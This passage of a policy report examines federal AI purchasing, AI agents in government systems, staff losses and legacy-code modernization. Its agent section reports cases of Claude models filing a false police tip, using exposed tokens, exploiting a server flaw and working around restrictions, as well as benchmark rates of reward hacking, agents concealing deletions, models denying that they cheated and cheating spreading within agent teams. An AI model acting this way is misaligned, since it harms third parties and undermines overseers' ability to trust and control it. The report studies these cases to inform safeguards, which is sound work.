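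The trial period for successor models makes it safer to stay with the same vendor. It gives the agency no access to competing models and does not cover the time needed to rebuild a system around one. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, even with three competitors ready. To switch within 30 days, an agency would need to have tested an alternative in advance. GSA's USAi platform makes that testing easier for ordinary office work.

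The vendor pays only a modest share of removal costs. Suppose an agency has a $3.5 million order with a vendor that breaks the terms, and moving to a competitor would cost $3 million. The vendor would owe at most $875,000, or 29 percent of the cost of moving, and perhaps less if some of the work does not count as decommissioning. It would owe nothing under this term if the agency left because it had found a better or cheaper model.

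Under the introductory deals of 2025, the cap would have let agencies recover almost nothing. A quarter of a $1 order is 25 cents, however much it costs to remove the product. Agencies therefore depend most on a vendor's good behavior when a product is nearly free.

The rules also do little about disputes over permitted uses, like the one that ended the Pentagon's use of Claude. GSA's clause overrides vendor terms that conflict with it, but now that GSA has narrowed the license, it is less clear that a vendor's ban on a particular use would conflict. The government can also order agencies to drop a model for its own reasons, and the agencies would then bear the cost.

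### Purchases outside the clause

GSA's deviation covers GSA's contracting offices and the contracts they manage. When VA or the Department of Homeland Security writes its own contract, it can copy the clause but doesn't have to. If Oracle added an AI assistant to VA's health record system under the existing contract, GSA's clause would not automatically apply. To get similar terms, VA would have to negotiate with a vendor it cannot easily replace. M-25-21 would still require VA to test the assistant if its output were a main basis for decisions about patients' care.

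A clause in the FAR would close most of this gap. The government has begun turning its FAR overhaul into formal rules, but Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* lists the subjects of the first four proposals as competition, planning, terminations and protests, none of them AI. Until a FAR clause exists, vendors may face different AI terms at each agency, and an agency with weak terms may not realize what they leave out.

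The military has the largest exemptions. The Defense Department's four AI agreements of July 2025 are generally not subject to the FAR. All three OMB memoranda also exclude national security systems, such as the classified networks on which the military used Claude. The Pentagon can set equally strict rules for itself, and its testing office has more expertise than most civilian agencies. But if its leaders decide to use a system against the testers' advice, as they did with the health record system, neither OMB's memoranda nor GSA's clause would stop them.

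Agencies that do have these rights will need people to choose realistic cases, work out the correct answers, run the tests and decide whether a failure is serious enough to delay an update. Many of these agencies are already short of technical experts. Zava warns that a buyer without its own tests can only wait out a trial period. GSA could spare agencies some of this work by sharing test cases for common tasks, such as summarizing public comments or answering questions about benefits. A hospital or claims office would still have to write cases for its own work, preferably before the vendor announces a new model and the 30 days begin.

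## AI agents inside government systems

An AI agent can open a record, change it and pass the result to another office, whereas a chatbot only produces text and an employee decides what to do with it. Agents could save much more work, but they could also repeat the worst failure of VA's health record system, which accepted clinicians' orders and then lost them. Most of the public evidence on how agents behave comes from AI developers and outside testers rather than agencies.

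### Two federal deployments

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in December 2025 that it was making AI agents available to all its employees, who can choose whether to use them. The closest military equivalent is Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform from which the Pentagon removed Claude.

| | FDA's agents | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Help with meetings, product reviews, safety monitoring and inspections | Analyze intelligence and pick out potential targets |
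| Data it reaches | Agency work in a secure government cloud | Military intelligence, including on classified networks |
| Who approves its actions | The FDA promised human oversight but did not say who approves which steps | People assess the potential targets |
| Published results | The announcement gave no error rates | Officials have praised the new models' speed and popularity with users |

Human approval of an AI agent's work is a strong safeguard only when the approver can check that work against something other than the agent's own account. An FDA reviewer who opens every document an agent cites could catch an invented or outdated fact, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would probably miss it.

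The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, was less advanced. In September 2026 it still could not build agents, according to the defense official who compared it unfavorably with using Claude at home. The complaint suggests the Pentagon lacked connections to its own systems more than it lacked capable models.

### Accounts, old records and empty results

A chatbot can be useful without any connection to an agency's databases, because employees can paste in text and copy out the answer. An agent that processes benefit applications needs an account in each database it uses, permission to read certain records, and perhaps permission to change them. The agency also has to decide whether to give the agent its own account or let it use an employee's. With an employee's account, the agent can usually reach everything the employee can, and the database's log will record the agent's changes as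 the employee's.

The agent also depends on records that other people and programs created. Suppose it consults three databases for each application, and each one supplies a current, correctly matched record 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three records will be right in about 97 percent of cases, and the other 3 percent of decisions will rest on at least one bad record even if the model makes no mistakes. These numbers are invented, but HealthCare.gov did have problems with mismatched records.

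An experienced clerk may notice that an address is ten years old and call the applicant. A model can do something similar only if its input includes the date of the address and its designers have given it a way to pause and request confirmation.

Some failures produce no error message. Suppose a hospital's agent searches for a patient's allergies, but its account has no access to the database that holds them. Some software would report an error, but some would return an empty list, and the agent might conclude that the patient has no known allergies. The doctor would see no sign in the agent's report that the search had failed.

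VA's wrong drug codes caused much the same problem without AI. The new system's own records were correct, and the error appeared only in the data it sent to VistA. The agency and its contractors would have to find and fix a fault like that themselves, because a better model would not repair the connection.

### What Claude did on real websites

Permissions matter even more because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several cases from the company's own tests and everyday work. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. None came from an agency's own use of Claude, so they are evidence about the model's behavior, not about any government deployment.

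In the best-known case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form for an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." Anthropic believes that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it was sample content.

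The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. Philadelphia police say the company told them on October 7, while Anthropic says October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether a similar tip would reach investigators.

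Bot Mutiny also described cases that are closer to what could go wrong inside an agency. Claude Mythos 5 came across working access tokens in the settings of a local government's online property map and used them to query the server directly. During a statistics project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required fee. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in the university's server and used that flaw to run commands there.

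The access tokens were exposed before Claude found them. Old government systems probably contain many similar weaknesses, which do little harm as long as nobody looks for them. An agent that gets blocked during a routine task might find one by accident and use it, even with no attacker involved.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has changed its training and built tools that blocked all the reported cases in its tests. But Anthropic already knew those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools would catch new ones.

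Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. An agency would struggle to do the same, because most of its agents would be useless without access to live systems. It could instead limit each agent to a short list of websites and databases, and require a person to approve anything the agent sends outside the agency.

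Anthropic's earlier investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how long an incident can stay hidden even when a company has complete records. It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

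Anthropic found three of the cases after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

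GSA's new contract clause gives agencies a summary of an agent's recorded steps, but Anthropic had far more detailed records and still took months to find some incidents. Few agencies could search as thoroughly. They would do better to decide before launch which actions should trigger an alert, such as a request to an unfamiliar website or the use of a credential that the agency never gave the agent.

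### How often agents cheat

Anthropic's cases show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. The security company Gray Swan measures one part of the problem, reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to appear successful without doing the task properly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

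| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

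In one scenario from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. A federal records office could easily give an agent a similar routine task.

The most useful result for a buyer may be how much one company's models differ. Google's models cheated in 8.0 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. An agency that approves "Gemini" without specifying a version, or lets the vendor substitute a cheaper model without a new test, therefore knows little about its risk of cheating.

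The percentages should not be used to forecast how often agents will cheat on government work. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of benefit claims or hospital orders, and an agency's permissions and instructions could make cheating easier or harder. The ranking is more likely to carry over than the exact rates. The rates also don't measure honest mistakes, so an agent with a low rate can still send a referral to a clinic that closed last year.

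*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. A study that Anthropic published in August, cited by InternetUA, provides some evidence for this. It found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high score on a test for cheating is therefore a good reason to reject a model for sensitive work, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted.

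Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, 37 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. Warnings cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Under the strictest warning, which listed the prohibited methods and threatened automatic failure, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Models also searched the web less and probed the test infrastructure more. Hacking tasks may invite such behavior, but the pattern suggests that agencies should block forbidden actions in software rather than rely on written instructions.

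Asking an agent what it did cannot replace checking its work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

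Teams of agents may behave worse than any agent tested alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record.

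An agency might assign one agent to read applications, another to check them and a third to draft decisions. Vaid's results suggest that if these agents share a work log, the agency should remove a bad shortcut from the log as well as reject it. The agency should still keep the original entry in a separate archive that investigators can read but the agents can't.

### An invented example: 1,200 misrouted orders

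If an agent in a hospital network routes 10,000 orders a day and sends 0.2 percent of them to the wrong place without an error message, it misroutes 20 orders a day. If nobody notices for 60 days, the total reaches 1,200.

| Change to the example | Orders misrouted before anyone notices |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| Error rate falls by half, to 0.1% | 600 |
| Error rate falls by nine-tenths, to 0.02% | 120 |
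| Agent handles only 1,000 orders a day | 120 |
| Staff notice after 7 days | 140 |
| Staff notice after 1 day | 20 |

The total number of misrouted orders is the product of three numbers, so halving any one of them halves the total, but some are much easier to cut than others. Noticing the problem after one day eliminates 98 percent of the misrouted orders. To get the same result by improving accuracy alone, the agent's error rate would have to fall from one order in 500 to one in 30,000.

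An automatic nightly comparison of signed and received orders would reveal the problem within a day. A similar check could have exposed VA's unknown queue. The comparison must get each order's intended destination from a source other than the agent. Otherwise, an order that reached the wrong clinic would count as delivered.

If an automatic comparison is impossible, staff can check a random sample. If they check 100 orders a day, they would have about an 18 percent chance of finding a misrouted one each day, and on average they would find the first after five or six days. By then the agent would have misrouted about 110. At an error rate of 0.02 percent, the agent would misroute only two orders a day, but staff would need about 50 days to find one, and by then it would have misrouted about 100. When staff check one order in a hundred, about a hundred errors occur on average before they find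 the first, whatever the error rate.

Requiring a person to approve every order would be expensive and might not work. At 30 seconds each, approving 10,000 orders a day would take 83 hours, the full working time of about ten people. These reviewers would also miss any error that occurred after they clicked "approve."

Limiting the agent to 1,000 orders a day reduces the harm as much as making it ten times as accurate, but it also gives up nine-tenths of the benefit. A limit is therefore most useful in the first weeks, when staff know least about how the agent fails.

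An average can also hide a complete failure in one place. If a small clinic should receive 20 orders a day and the agent misroutes all of them, the network's error rate is still 0.2 percent. A daily count of the orders each clinic receives would reveal the failure at once, because that clinic's count would drop to zero.

Noticing the fault helps only if the hospital can stop the agent and route orders another way. If the agent has to keep running for 30 more days while engineers fix it, it will misroute another 600 orders. Staff can correct those by hand if the nightly comparison identifies them and the hospital has enough people to do it. Fast detection is the most valuable safeguard in this example if the hospital also keeps a working backup.

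### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious allegation about AI in a federal system concerns old data. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, described press reports that cited US officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

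Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the cause remains in dispute.

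The accounts may be more compatible than they sound. If a database still listed the building as a military site, Maven could have processed the entry as designed, and a person could have approved the target after seeing the same outdated entry.

Speed would make such an error harder to catch. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. If analysts spent 15 minutes comparing each target with recent imagery, a day's targets would take 250 hours of work. That is possible, but only if commanders assigned enough analysts and waited for the results.

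To settle the cause, the Pentagon would have to disclose how old the information on the school was, whether AI had selected or prioritized the target, what the person who approved the strike could see, and who received the reported warnings. Without those facts, neither the strike nor Amodei's point about human approval establishes whether AI caused the deaths.

### NIST's work on identity, logging and testing

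The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the main federal office working on standards for AI agents. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. In February it announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports voluntary industry standards and research on agents' security and identity.

In a related concept paper published the same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked how organizations should identify agents, control what they may access and log what they do. This work addresses the problem of agents borrowing employees' accounts. If an agent has its own identity, a log can show which agent changed a record and on whose authority. The agency can also cancel that agent's access without locking out an employee.

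Agent identities and activity logs would have made some of Claude's unintended actions easier to trace, but they cannot show whether an action was correct. An agent with a valid account and a perfect log can still act on an outdated record. An agency would have to test for such errors with cases from its own work, including some with deliberately outdated or missing data.

Cheating by AI agents makes test results harder to trust. NIST analyzed records of past tests and found agents using information they would not have had in real use, such as published solutions to the task. People confirmed each case of successful cheating NIST reported, but NIST warned that its detection tool might have missed others. It concluded that cheating is already a challenge for evaluators and called for shared methods of detecting and preventing it.

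Suppose an agent passes 90 of an agency's 100 test cases, but 30 of those passes relied on answers it found in a shared folder. The score would not show that the agency has evidence of only 60 real successes. Before launch, staff should read a sample of the agent's transcripts and remove anything from the test system that would not be available in real work. NIST's agent standards are voluntary, so agencies will have to follow them only if OMB, a contract or their own leaders require it.

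## Is health record software a fair guide to AI?

The case for expecting federal AI programs to go the way of VA's health record system has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large federal technology programs failed mainly because of the agencies that bought them.
2. Those agencies have not changed.
3. Buying and running AI takes the same abilities.
4. Federal AI programs will therefore fail in similar ways.

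The Niskanen Center, a think tank, accepts much of this. Its *AI in government* warns that the vendor incentives and scattered decisions seen in earlier modernization efforts can also undermine promising AI tools. But the evidence that agencies were the main cause is mixed. Agencies have also changed since 2025, mostly by losing technical staff, which makes the forecast gloomier.

### How much the buyer explains

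Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, blames the way government works. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) compares two federal launches. An in-house team at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) built Direct File, a free tax-filing tool, and 90 percent of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The Education Department relied on traditional contracts for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of parents' income.

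The comparison suggests that skilled staff matter, but some of the difference may come from the size of the job, since Direct File was a pilot and the aid form had to serve students nationwide.

The evidence from the health record programs is also mixed. The Defense Department finished its rollout long before VA, but both departments' systems misplaced orders and frustrated users. Differences between buyers explain even less of the most extreme cost overruns, which follow a similar pattern in federal agencies and private firms.

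### Technical staff since 2025

About 12 technologists were hired for every 100 who left the federal government between January 20 and December 31, 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications employees left, for a net loss of 17,228 after new hiring. Across the whole workforce, agencies hired roughly 32 people for every 100 who left, based on 352,285 departures and the net loss of nearly 238,000 calculated by the Pew Research Center.

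Layoffs forced out only about 450 of the technologists. Another 8,910 IT and telecommunications workers took the administration's deferred resignation offer, MeriTalk reported. Many former employees say they did not leave voluntarily, because they risked being laid off if they stayed.

The IRS had some of the deepest cuts. Its IT department shrank by 42 percent in a year, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. Of the employees the department lost, 2,497 left the agency and 1,143 moved to the chief operating officer's staff, so the IRS may still have the skills of nearly a third of them.

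Treasury leaders expect AI to help make up for the IRS's smaller workforce, according to the department's tax inspector general (TIGTA, 2025). The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the agency lacked some of the skills needed to manage them. GAO concluded that the staff cuts and the lack of a strategic plan made the IRS's AI efforts more likely to fail.

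Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Nextgov/FCW that the departures had caused disruption but no "major system disruptions across the board." The same article reported that the departures had stalled the overhaul of a disease-tracking system and slowed the modernization of tax systems at the IRS. Both accounts can be true, because an existing system can keep running for some time after the people who were supposed to replace it have left.

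Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, points out that agencies lacked technical skills long before 2025. His office is recruiting through the US Tech Force, which aims to hire 1,000 early-career technologists, enough to replace about 6 percent of the net loss. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, said some of the new programs duplicate teams the administration had closed.

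AI specialists were especially easy to dismiss. At least a quarter of the AI jobs that agencies had advertised since 2016 were posted in 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the cuts began. Researchers do not know how many left. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) blames the cuts on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led for its first four months. The cuts also eliminated 18F, GSA's in-house digital services team, and halted Direct File, Pahlka's example of what a skilled team could do.

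### Whether AI takes the same abilities

The 13 purchases that GAO studied had vague requirements and too few experts, much like the health record programs. The public AI inventories are a broader source, but they leave out the Defense Department. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in 2025, five times as many as in 2023.

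Contractors helped develop 72 percent of the AI uses in full operation, but only about half of those that agencies had not yet deployed. These figures cover only the 1,600 or so uses for which agencies disclosed the developer. Brookings suggests that agencies may be doing more of their newest work themselves, or that they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to turn it into a working system. If the second explanation is right, agencies still depend on outside companies for the hardest part.

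In their 2025 inventories, agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and appeals, for more than 85 percent of the high-impact AI uses in operation. Congress and the public cannot check a safeguard that an agency has not described. However, a blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped a test, and the inventories came before OMB's April 2026 deadline for adopting the safeguards.

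AI also requires skills that older software did not. If an ordinary database query gives a strange result, an administrator can trace the logic step by step. Staff may be unable to do that when a model recommends denying a benefit, so they need to know how to test the model by giving it test cases and checking its outputs.

### Replacing a model and replacing a record system

An agency can replace an AI model without moving decades of records, because the records stay in its own database. The agency's software sends text to the model through a standard interface and gets text back, so in the simplest case a programmer only has to direct the text to a different model. To leave Oracle, however, VA would have to convert its hospitals again.

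Agencies can also buy AI in small pieces. Among the AI uses with a reported status, nearly 60 percent were pilots or not yet in operation. An agency can drop a trial cheaply, as VA did with SoKat. Longer projects carry a higher risk of overruns, so short trials are a good reason to expect fewer enormous overruns.

But prompts, custom-trained models and staff routines can make it hard for an agency to switch models, and the Pentagon took months to replace Claude. Brookings notes that government approvals also slow a switch, because a major change to a system usually triggers a new security assessment.

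Models can also change faster than agencies approve them. Suppose a vendor releases a new version every four months and an agency takes nine months to test and authorize one. By the time staff can use it, the vendor has released two more. The agency can skip some tests, use an older model, or pay for enough testers to keep up. It also has to start planning its budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, when it cannot know which models will be available or what they will cost.

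The ease of switching is therefore a strong objection for a chatbot that summarizes documents, but a much weaker one for an agent that changes records in several databases. An agency that runs 40 inexpensive tools on one company's model may also find that company as hard to leave as if it had signed one large contract.

### What coding agents have done with old systems

AI could also make health record software a less useful guide by cutting the cost of replacing software. In 2025, GAO identified 11 old federal systems as most in need of modernization, eight of which used outdated programming languages. By July 2025, agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten systems that GAO had flagged in 2019, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026).

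The cost of moving to a new system is part of the problem. In July 2026, GAO found that four projects backed by the government's Technology Modernization Fund had missed, or were on course to miss, their expected savings. Officials gave higher migration costs as one reason, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026).

The most detailed cost figures come from the Canadian province of Alberta, which had failed three times since 2016 to replace two systems for managing public buildings and construction. Replacing just one of them was expected to cost about C$54 million over four years. The province canceled that procurement and, in June 2025, gave the work to a small in-house team with AI coding tools. Ten months later, the team had spent C$858,000 and 643 employees were using the two new systems, according to Alberta's technology minister (Glubish,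 *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million*).

The team used AI to write requirements, which GAO often finds are poor. Staff had recorded more than 50 hours of video showing how they used the old systems, and Google's Gemini turned the recordings into detailed specifications within minutes. Glubish said this work would normally take consultants months.

Glubish's claim of a 95 percent saving is less certain, because it compares the C$54 million estimate with a projected final cost of C$2.64 million. At the team's current spending of about C$118,000 a month, that projection allows for another 15 months of work. The province also replaced contractors with its own experienced developers and began releasing updates every two weeks at the same time as it gave the team AI tools. The results therefore support Pahlka's argument for in-house skill as well as the case for AI.

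Alberta has since used Claude agents to review 466 million lines of government code in about 20 hours. BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* reports that staff reviewed the vulnerabilities before anyone fixed them. The province aims to cut the time and cost of modernization by 95 percent, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (2026). The announcement did not report how many faults the agents missed or how many of their warnings were wrong.

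US agencies have published less. An Air Force team used language models to translate COBOL, an old programming language common in government, into Java. The first translations were often incoherent, but the team later built agents that could rewrite the code, according to its chief technology officer (Stanley, *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*). Stanley gave no error rate or cost. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, tested a more limited step and found that models can reliably describe the logic of old code at scale.

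Newer models are better at translating the code. Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's latest models mostly passed the company's COBOL migration tests, but cautioned that the new program must also preserve the old one's business rules and exact arithmetic. If a rounding error added one cent to each of 70 million monthly payments, the program would run normally but overpay by $700,000 a month.

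That risk explains some of the alarm in Congress. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in April 2025, House Democrats asked the Social Security Administration's watchdog whether rapidly replacing the agency's COBOL code could interrupt payments. In December, Moore and DelBene (2025), two House Democrats, questioned the IRS's use of AI on the code that manages taxpayer data. Their letter cited studies of earlier models, so its argument about accuracy is weaker now. The IRS would still need to run the old and new programs on the same tax records and explain every difference.

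Better coding tools would only partly help VA. It could use them to maintain VistA more cheaply, which would make the old system a better fallback, but it cannot have an AI agent rebuild software that Oracle owns. AI also cannot rewire a hospital, and the staff would still have to learn any new system.

### Pahlka's case against more rules

Translating a program into a modern language also does not simplify the rules it carries out. According to StationLM's summary of The AI Policy Podcast's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026), Pahlka said that the COBOL in state unemployment systems matters less than the volume of regulations those systems must follow.

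She argues that rules also become more rigid as they pass down through an agency. Her main example is a federal security law under which developers should choose the relevant safeguards from a list of about 300. In practice, several layers of managers must approve a launch, and most cannot judge which safeguards matter. Managers risk blame for leaving one out but almost none for demanding too many, so the team has to apply all 300. This can add months or years and takes time away from testing.

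Pahlka expects rules on AI to go the same way. One official, apparently worried about AI, told health researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms," which would have ruled out basic data analysis. Pahlka accepts that AI needs limits, but thinks hiring, more flexible budgets and fewer approvals would do more good than further mandates.

The loss of staff strengthens this argument. Suppose an agency has ten AI specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year, and its 40 AI tools each require 100 hours of paperwork. The paperwork takes 25 percent of the specialists' time. If four leave, it takes 42 percent of the remaining six's time, even though the rules have not changed.

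But the inventories suggest that rules can also become looser when agencies apply them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used the wording of OMB's definition of high-impact AI to exclude some tools, while Customs and Border Protection classified similar tools as high-impact. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the strictest category, including nine used by the Justice Department for law enforcement.

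The health record failures do not fit Pahlka's account neatly either. VA's 2018 contract had too few specific terms on incidents, and the department dropped an operational test that might have protected patients. Better rules could have helped, although VA would still have needed people able to enforce them.

The Federation of American Scientists, where Pahlka was a senior fellow in 2024, sees procurement as a potentially powerful way to make AI safer and more accountable, but warns that governments often lack the capacity to assess algorithms' risks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a new requirement would change what agencies do. A requirement to check for lost orders every night would probably be worth the effort, but a requirement to write another general risk statement might not.

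### Slow adoption and hasty adoption

*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives three arguments against the government waiting for all these problems to go away. The government may need advanced AI to deal with dangers that AI creates, such as new cyberattacks. Without it, officials may be unable to oversee companies that have it. And if agencies put off adoption, a crisis may force them to adopt powerful systems quickly, with little experience and few vendors to choose from.

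When the paper appeared in April 2025, private-sector job listings were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. Federal use has grown quickly since then, and the 2025 inventories list 69 percent more uses than the previous year's. That weakens the claim that agencies are barely adopting AI, but a count of uses cannot show whether they are catching up with private companies.

Forethought's argument about a future crisis depends on agencies learning from gradual adoption. The agencies in GAO's study had no system for recording such lessons, and many experienced technologists have left. Agencies that adopt AI early under those conditions could come to rely on it without gaining much expertise.

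The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls for faster adoption. It attributes delays to slow hiring, procurement rules and federal pay that tops out at around $250,000, far below what AI companies offer.

Others worry more about the government adopting AI too quickly. An essay in Lawfare warned against giving core government functions to companies' AI systems when agencies have already lost so much capacity. It argued that this would move important policy choices into procurement, where voters have less influence. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Forethought had said too little about the risks of its proposals, including greater government dependence on AI.

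DOGE's record suggests that haste, which Forethought fears will follow delay, can also slow adoption. Brookings argues that presenting AI as a way to cut jobs gave employees a reason to resist it. DOGE's access to personal data, which several courts found it could not justify, also made agencies more wary of sharing data.

Forethought acknowledges many of the dangers of haste and recommends more testing and backup systems. It also agrees with Brookings, Pahlka and the America First Policy Institute that agencies need more technical staff. The disagreement over what agencies should do until those staff arrive is harder to settle, because it is partly about facts and partly about values.

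| Question | Who disagrees | Facts or values | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the staff losses weakened agencies? | Barbaccia sees no major disruptions; Brookings says AI adoption became harder | Facts | Outages, project delays and unfilled jobs before and after 2025 |
| Do more procurement rules make AI safer? | The Federation of American Scientists thinks they can; Pahlka thinks they often backfire | Mostly facts | Faults found and staff hours spent under each rule |
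| Is slow adoption more dangerous than haste? | Forethought and the America First Policy Institute want to move faster; Lawfare's essay and the House Democrats stress the risks | Both | Results of trials, including the harm from waiting |

Suppose an AI system would pay 10,000 delayed benefit claims two months sooner but wrongly deny 50 people whom human staff would have approved. Even if a careful trial established both numbers, people could still disagree about whether faster payments for thousands justify the harm to those 50, or whether a quick appeal would make the trade acceptable.

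Forethought also gives great weight to preventing catastrophes such as pandemics and wars. Someone who accepts its estimate of those risks could still favor slower adoption because they feel a stronger duty to people who depend on benefits now. The objection in Lawfare to companies taking over government judgment would still apply even if their models made fewer mistakes than civil servants.
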